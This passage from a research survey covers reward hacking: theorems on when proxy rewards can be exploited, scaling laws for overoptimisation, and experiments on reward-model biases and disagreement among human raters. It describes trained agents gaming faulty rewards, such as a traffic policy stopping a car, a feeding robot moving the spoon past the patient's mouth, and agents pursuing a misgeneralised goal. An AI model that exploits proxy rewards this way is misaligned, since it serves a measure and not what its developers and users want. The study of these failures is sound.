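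These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point of proxy reward and 1 point of true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic half the time, earns 0.5 points of proxy reward and 1.5 points of true reward. Switching from the second plan to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

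A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a fixed direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless two reward functions have exactly the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other. Any finite set of policies, by contrast, allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions.

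Language models are random policies because they give every answer a probability, so almost any error in a reward model makes the reward model hackable in this sense. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10. A policy that gives the best answer 20 percent of the time and the worst answer the rest of the time has an average score of 2, while a policy that always gives the middle answer scores 1. But the first policy's answers are worth only 0.4 on average, compared with 1 for the second. However, a policy that fully optimised this reward model would always give the best answer.

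Training on a hackable reward therefore won't necessarily end badly. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition, which they acknowledge is conservative, because nobody can predict the path that optimisation takes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition particularly strict, and in one result applies it to just two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy.

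### A proxy that was good until training began

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a useful definition must do two more things. It must exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It must also state how bad a result has to be before it counts as hacking, since a mediocre result may not be. They define both by reference to a base policy, such as the starting model in training from human feedback. A reward $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if

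$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\tilde R]}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[R]}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}$ is the average over what happens under the base policy, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards there. The number $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs, in the notation of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), when optimising such a proxy produces a policy $\pi$ with $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$, meaning that it earns less true reward than the base policy did.

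A very high correlation is no protection. Consider a starting model that gives three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share under the starting model | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Confident bluff | 0.1% | 2 | −1 |

The correlation between the two rewards is 0.98, and a developer who checked a few hundred answers might never see a bluff. But a policy that fully optimises the proxy only bluffs, so its average true reward falls from 0.50 to −1. The correlation was calculated over the starting model's distribution of answers, which training changed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for departing from that distribution guarantees a minimum change in true reward, and that a stronger correlation requires a lighter penalty.

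This definition fits the usual complaint about reward hacking better than hackability does, because it depends on the policy that optimisation produces. However, its threshold is odd because it depends on where the policy started. In the effort example, a policy that moved from (2, 2, 6) to (5, 5, 0) would fall below its starting value and could count as hacking. One that moved from (0.5, 0.5, 9) to (5, 5, 0) could not, because it would not fall below its starting value, even though both policies would end up giving identical answers with no candour.

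### One wrong value out of four

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied how close to perfect a proxy must be to avoid these problems. In their simplest model, people give every possible state of the world a value from 0 to 1, and training produces an agent whose values are guaranteed to differ from theirs in at most a share $\beta$ of the states. The agent then optimises the world for its own values. They call those values catastrophic if, as the agent's power grows without limit, the outcome approaches the worst state by human standards.

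Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches as two trains approach.

| State of the junction | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right for three states out of four, but the wrong one is the highest, so a powerful agent crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people don't regard all states as equally good and give no state a perfect 1, catastrophic values can pass the test exactly when

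$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. A single error is enough, so only a test that allows no errors at all can exclude catastrophe. With 10 switches there are 1,024 configurations, and an agent could have the right value for 99.9 percent of them and still seek out the worst.

The condition about perfect states matters because the agent's values can't go above 1. If people gave the first row a 1, a mistaken 1 for the crash would only tie with it, so the agent would also have to undervalue the first row for the crash to be its clear favourite. In general, when people use at least three different values, catastrophe requires an error about every perfect state and at least one other error. People who would be fully satisfied with many outcomes can therefore tolerate more errors.

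When states vary continuously, no standard short of a perfect match with human values rules out catastrophic ones. Cross and colleagues allow the agent's values to differ from human values slightly everywhere and by a large amount only in a tiny share of cases. However small developers make these margins, some catastrophic set of values still falls within them. Such a set closely follows human values except for narrow spikes, one of which rises to 1 at the worst possible state.

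### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth raises a different objection to the theorem about omitted attributes. A realistic proxy might include every attribute people care about but simplify how they combine. For example, if the true value is a weighted sum of two attributes with unknown weights, people might just add the two. The theorem doesn't apply to such a proxy because it omits no attributes. Neth still thinks proxies with missing attributes are worth studying, since some things are very hard to measure.

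Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion. They assume that the agent wants more of every attribute that people care about, but may trade the attributes off at different rates than people would. The agent will then reach a state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, when the possible states are bounded, the agent could end up in any such state, depending on its values, including the one that people like least. For example, a restaurant agent may value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but trade them off in a way that leads it to give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

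In the effort example, a proxy with the right square roots but only half the proper weight on candour leads to a split of about (4.4, 4.4, 1.1). Its true value is 5.27, close to the best possible 5.48. If the proxy instead adds up the units of effort, with a 1 percent bonus for accuracy, all 10 units go to accuracy and the true value is 3.16, which is worse than the 4.47 that results from leaving out candour altogether. The weights are nearly equal, as they should be, but the proxy omits the diminishing returns to each attribute. A reward model could easily have this flaw, because answers that are all fairly balanced provide little evidence of how quickly extra accuracy loses its value to people when everything else is neglected.

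Including every attribute limits the damage. In this example, no proxy that increases with all three attributes can lead to a true value below 3.16, because the agent never wastes effort. The usefulness of this limit depends on how bad the most lopsided outcome would be.

### From possible to likely

These theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but they don't prove that training finds them. Cross and colleagues emphasise this limit and describe the spiked values in their proof as not particularly natural. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each set of values that training might produce. They suggest assuming that simpler values are more likely, but the estimate would then depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

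The railway example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose training gets one of the four values wrong, each with equal probability, and replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if the crash's value is replaced with a number above 0.9, which happens 2.5 percent of the time. In three quarters of cases the agent still chooses the best state. But a larger world has more chances for such an error. With 1,000 disastrous states, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the highest value, the probability of disaster is about 63 percent, because a single such error is enough if the agent is powerful. Neither figure is a forecast, because real errors are not independent.

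Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. They say that a proxy stays safe only under narrow conditions, and that nobody can tell in advance where true value starts to fall. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Not knowing where the turning point lies is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that training will reach it. Maier and colleagues also stress that training never fully achieves its objective, and falling short could sometimes keep a policy away from the proxy's worst extremes.

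Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go beyond existence by calculating how much a proxy must convey about what people want. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. To keep its average true reward at or above a safe level $V^\dagger$, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{v} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2 \frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - v}\right] \text{ bits}$$

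of information about the true reward. Here $v$ is slightly above the average true reward that the agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal, and $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that it could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits. A pairwise comparison supplies at most one.

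The calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but reward models are meant to generalise. Marklund and colleagues also treat the case in which outcomes form groups of equal value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. But if the groups are so broad that the agent can nearly always reach any one of them, $p$ is close to 1 and the minimum in the same example falls to about 2.3 bits. The result therefore depends mostly on how well human values generalise, which is an input to the theorem. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can do better than none. Methods such as quantilizers, which choose at random among high-scoring options, are meant to exploit this possibility.

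*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) represents the intended target by a family of proxies, each with its own examples and its own standard for success. The learner sees some of these proxies, and the main question is whether success on them generalises to the others. For instance, a developer could train a model on accuracy and clarity and keep candour back as a test. This would reveal the problem in the effort example, but only if somebody had thought of candour.

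## Experiments in which the true goal is known

It is hard to check whether a policy does what people want when nobody can state exactly what that is. Some experimenters therefore choose the goal themselves. They fix a true reward, give the learner only a degraded signal of it, such as a limited number of comparisons or comparisons with errors, and score the learner's behaviour by the true reward. In games and robot simulations, the true reward is usually a formula. For language models, it is usually a large reward model that replaces human raters, because measuring small effects with real people would take very many judgements.

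### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues used this design to test their prediction that low reward variance slows learning. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preference. ArmoRM chose between pairs of answers to 80 percent of the prompts in UltraFeedback, and the researchers trained reward models on those choices. They used the remaining prompts to train the policy, which was Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

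They made five reward models by varying the source of the pairs, from only answers written by the starting policy to only answers from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth from ArmoRM's own scores, keeping the answers in the same order but shrinking the gaps between them. They then put all the rewards on the same scale, so that variance would reflect how well each model separated the policy's answers.

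| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

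After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. The perfect ranker improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, one of the five trained reward models worked better than the true reward, which separated the policy's answers less than any of the five did.

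That advantage could disappear with longer training. With the trained reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit the models' errors. This was especially likely with reward models that ranked UltraFeedback answers well but the policy's own answers poorly.

The correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be slow. The researchers also note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. Among the five trained reward models, those with lower variance also have lower accuracy on the policy's own answers, so comparing them cannot show which of the two mattered. The perfect ranker and the true reward are more informative because they combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

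In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several starting policies with four public reward models. The model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not the largest gains in the true reward. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, as their theory predicts.

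None of the flat rewards in these experiments resulted from vague judgements. The experiments confirm that a flat reward slows the training of a real language model, but they don't show how often vague feedback produces one.

### When the proxy and the truth part

The later reversal was already familiar. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion parameters, define the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

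$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the true score under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and returns to its starting value when $d$ reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

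Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the true score, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but collecting four times as many did. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy had only the same effect as stopping early. The true score at any given distance from that policy was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh feedback in $k$ rounds should add $\beta d \ln k$ to the true score, under simplifying assumptions they did not test.

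Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. Correcting for length in training did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on length.

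Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of feedback matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, selected answers by best-of-$n$, and recorded the highest true score each proxy reached. The gain closely followed

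$$a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. By this formula, the first 13,000 comparisons provide more than half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, but both fitted far better than a straight line.

Their theory also gives a limit on drift. If the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain can't exceed

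$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the second term, more drift can't raise this limit, though it can still expose the proxy's errors. Developers should therefore allow more drift when they have more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number.

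Aouad and colleagues then made the simulated rater fallible by having it choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. This changed 33.6 percent of the labels, but the same curve still fitted well. The result is encouraging for random errors, but the simulated mistakes were independent and most common when the two answers were nearly equal. Consistent mistakes, or raters with conflicting standards, could have a very different effect.

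### Sudden failures in more capable learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the learner's ability instead of the amount of feedback. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave a goal the wrong weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and some measured the right quantity in too few places.

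In one traffic task, the true goal was to keep average commuting time low, but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

Five of the nine rewards that Pan and colleagues tested led to worse results on the true goal as networks grew. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, and a developer extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted the change. Longer training, finer control and better observations sometimes had similar effects. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compared each policy with a trusted one, but every detector performed poorly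 on at least one task.

Most of the faulty rewards were positively correlated with the true ones, even when optimising them did harm. The other four rewards caused no such decline, and in Riverraid larger networks generally had better true scores as well. Gao and colleagues compared language models of only two sizes. The larger one gained less from training but reached its best true score at almost the same distance from its starting point. Greater capability therefore does not always make a faulty reward more harmful.

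*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* takes up the problem of a proxy with a known correlation to a hidden truth. Its method trains the policy against the worst true reward that would have the assumed correlation $r$ with the proxy. With both rewards in standard deviations, the policy's true improvement is at least

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

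where $m$ is the gain in proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far behaviour has moved from a reference policy. With $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of 0.46. With a correlation of 0.6, the bound is −0.2, so the policy could be worse than the reference. In five simulated tasks, the method had better worst-case results than the earlier penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues, and it varied less as the true correlation changed. It does require developers to choose a value for $r$, which they usually can't measure.

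### Learned rewards that pass their tests

Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty rewards by hand. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards that a model had learned from comparisons. They defined success with a formula in three simulated robot tasks and used it to label 52,326 comparisons for each task. The reward model had access to all the information it needed.

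| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Nearly all the feeding examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head scored higher than feeding the patient. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in training. The robot folded its arm and spun at speeds that never appeared in the comparisons.

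The learned rewards scored these policies above policies that did the task properly, so the failure came from the rewards, not the optimisation. The accuracy test did not detect this problem because the new comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data.

Tien and colleagues then varied the feedback directly. In one test, the reward model received information about the spoon but not the food. Success at feeding fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot given the same limited information but the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time. The robot could therefore do the task without information about the food, but the reward model needed it to learn what the rater wanted.

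In another test, the simulated rater skipped any pair in which both attempts were poor. The resulting reward model predicted new comparisons at least as accurately as one trained with a rater who judged every pair without error, but it led to a far worse policy. Developers who discard "can't tell" answers may create a similar gap in their data, though human raters also skip pairs for other reasons.

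Errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model also left test accuracy high but made the policies worse. The theory that such errors help, by revealing how strong a preference is, assumes unlimited comparisons, so this result need not contradict it. Aouad and colleagues still found their curve with similar errors, but they only selected among answers that the starting model had written. Tien and colleagues ran a million steps of reinforcement learning, which could take a robot much further from the behaviour the rater had judged. Adding a penalty for departing from that behaviour made performance even worse, because the robot exploited the penalty too.

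Removing irrelevant information, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position, which the reward model needed. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger reward model was enough. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added a signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch, which is close to giving the model the definition of success.

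### Which examples separate two goals

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the errors that Tien and colleagues studied to goal misgeneralisation, which usually means learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, as in the earlier example of the maze with green exits. The best-known example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewards the player only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end.

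The experiment is useful because the researchers could control exactly how often the two goals differed. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing its position in more levels reduced it further.

In a maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training gave no reason to favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the learner's own tendencies.

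Later work confirmed the result and tested how much variety is needed. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. It collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that moved right at random, but the paper suggests this was only because it avoided hazards better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. More variety was needed in the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained with cheese near the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the cheese was placed across quite a large area during training.

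*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy. In two of its three games, agents did well on levels where the goals coincide, regardless of the share or the training method. Testing on those levels could not have revealed which goal an agent had learned. The same problem arises with human feedback when a reward model is tested only on pairs in which the better answer is also longer.

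### Length and style in current reward models

Gao and colleagues had already noticed optimised policies writing very long answers where short ones would have been better. But a correlation between length and score doesn't prove a bias, since longer answers may contain more of what people want. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore used school mathematics problems, whose answers are either right or wrong. For each one, they produced a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a padded version of the right answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or padded.

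None of the five reward models tested did. The oldest, based on a language model called DeBERTa, chose the right answer about as often as chance when that answer was concise, but much more often when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Across a broad test, one of these newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27, so relying on a simple correlation would have led to the wrong correction.

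Fein and colleagues found other biases as well:

| What they changed | Result in the five reward models |
|---|---|
| Added an expression of doubt to the right answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average |
| Had the user suggest a wrong answer | The reward models sided with the user 24 to 63 percent of the time, on questions they could otherwise get right |
| Moved the right answer to another place in the list of options | Results changed by 2 to 28 percent |

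All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher without an admission of doubt than with one. These models penalise candour, whereas the proxy in the earlier example of accuracy, clarity and candour ignored it.

Other tests look for a wider range of superficial features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. The hardest part of the RM-Bench test pairs a good answer in a plain style with a worse one in a more elaborate style, and *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance on it. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test made of pairs in which real users voted for the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. This test checks a reward model against people's choices instead of a definition of quality, although those choices may also be biased.

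Removing a bias is harder than measuring it. Fein and colleagues identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguished padded answers from concise ones and subtracted it. This cut the correlation between length and score in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy across the five models on a general test fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The method failed for the bias toward agreeing with users, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

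Successfully correcting one flaw in a reward can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the newer reward models, and in some runs subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same even with the penalty, so a developer who relied on those questions would have missed the harm.

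Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias was removed or replaced with another, even if the true reward of every answer is known. To tell which happened, developers have to examine what the policy writes after training and track several features at once. The researchers reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish that it had worked.

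### The limits of a stand-in for the truth

When another model defines the truth, an experiment can't detect faults in that model. If that model favours long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues name a related gap as the main limitation of their study. They measured the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not between the labels and what people intended. They cite the robot hand as an example, since the raters' judgments would have counted as the truth.

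The simulated raters are also more decisive than people. In the main experiments by Gao and colleagues, the simulated rater always chose the answer with the higher score, however small the difference. The rater in Aouad and colleagues' error-free tests did the same, choosing at random only when the scores were equal. Adding Bradley-Terry errors makes a simulated rater less reliable, but each answer still has a definite value that more comparisons would eventually reveal.

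Researchers must also decide which reward to treat as the true one. In the diabetes task, Pan and colleagues trained the policy to reduce the patient's health risk, but their true goal was to minimize the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. This was a failure for a patient who struggles to pay, but a patient with good insurance might have considered lower health risk the true goal and the result a success.

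There may not be a true reward. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) argues that people choose a reward function based on what they believe an agent can do and how they expect it to act. If those beliefs are wrong, it may be impossible to write a reward function that meets their expectations both in the situation they imagine and in the real one. In that case, the one true reward function that some methods search for does not exist. Experiments with a known goal exclude this case because the stand-in for human judgment scores every answer, even on questions about which the people it replaces have no opinion.

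## Studies of the people who give the feedback

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers often disagree about which is better. In early datasets, agreement was 73 percent among InstructGPT's contractors and 63 percent between raters and researchers for the HH-RLHF comparisons. Newer datasets also record how strongly each rater felt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which together contain about 22,000 pairs of answers with three to five raters each. Raters favoured different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

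Zhang and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared distance between two raters' answers on the preference scale, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average expected if their answers were unrelated. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so the squared distances were only 27 and 39 percent smaller than expected by chance. Some tasks give far better results. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated answers from language models, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967.

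Fewer studies collect the same person's judgment twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only strong ones to test their models.

Ignoring ties, two explanations fit the 68 percent. People may have had firm preferences on 36 percent of the pairs and picked at random on the rest. Or they may have had a mild preference on every pair and chosen the answer they favoured 80 percent of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two people with the same mild preferences would also agree only 68 percent of the time, so disagreement between raters doesn't prove that their tastes differ.

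Raters are more consistent in some other judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

### Why raters disagree

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that developers should fix, such as that caused by inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement they should keep because it reflects people's beliefs and experience. The two can be hard to tell apart. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that the causes of disagreement interact, so different groups of people may read an ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways.

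Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could fall into several categories. The table shows most of the categories.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or sections with headings | 20% | 32% |
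| Unclear request | Asked to act as a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Two ways of refusing | Asked why Latinos are privileged, one answer says that all people can have both privilege and oppression, and the other apologises and rejects the assumption | 20% | 0% |
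| Mistakes in an answer | Raters miss an error or weigh it differently | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. In the length category, raters often disagreed about how much detail they wanted, which is a useful correction to the usual complaint that raters favour long answers. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking the raters, and when three of the researchers classified the same new examples, they agreed moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. Their method also can't distinguish a lasting preference for short answers from a temporary one.

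Raters can also use the same word for different standards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could be consistent, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal the problem. Interviews might reveal it, and the remedy would be clearer instructions rather than a separate reward model for each person. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says that AI companies normally keep their instructions to raters private, and that OpenAI published those for InstructGPT but later deleted them.

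Reward models preserve little of this disagreement. Ordinary training reduces raters' judgements to a ranking of answers by how often they win, and developers often take a majority vote before training. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual judgement. One public model, Skywork, gave its favoured answer an average 84 percent chance of winning when raters agreed, and 76 percent when most raters had called the pair a tie. AI judges also tended to pick a winner where people were divided, which penalised models that asked what the user meant when a request was unclear.

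### Answers without opinions

Differences in taste can explain disagreement between raters only if the raters have real preferences. Survey researchers have doubted that people always do since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave almost random answers. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person has no real opinion but answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change its results dramatically, but some rating tools offer no such option. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. It had no midpoint, so raters had to favour one answer.

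The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in 1995, in which people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher rating, or react differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate. Their answers reflect something they care about, but a different question might have brought out something else.

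In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold their judgements of chatbot answers. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per participant, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91 percent of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

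People in the experiment readily defended choices they hadn't made. This doesn't mean their original choices were arbitrary, because they could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some of their explanations still drew on the answer they had actually chosen.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in existing training data, and added two categories. A measurement artefact is a rating that reflects a problem with the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale or not reading the answer. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not yet be settled. They recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, repairing tasks that produce artefacts, and training on genuine preferences.

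They used two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. They searched for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20 percent), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36 percent).

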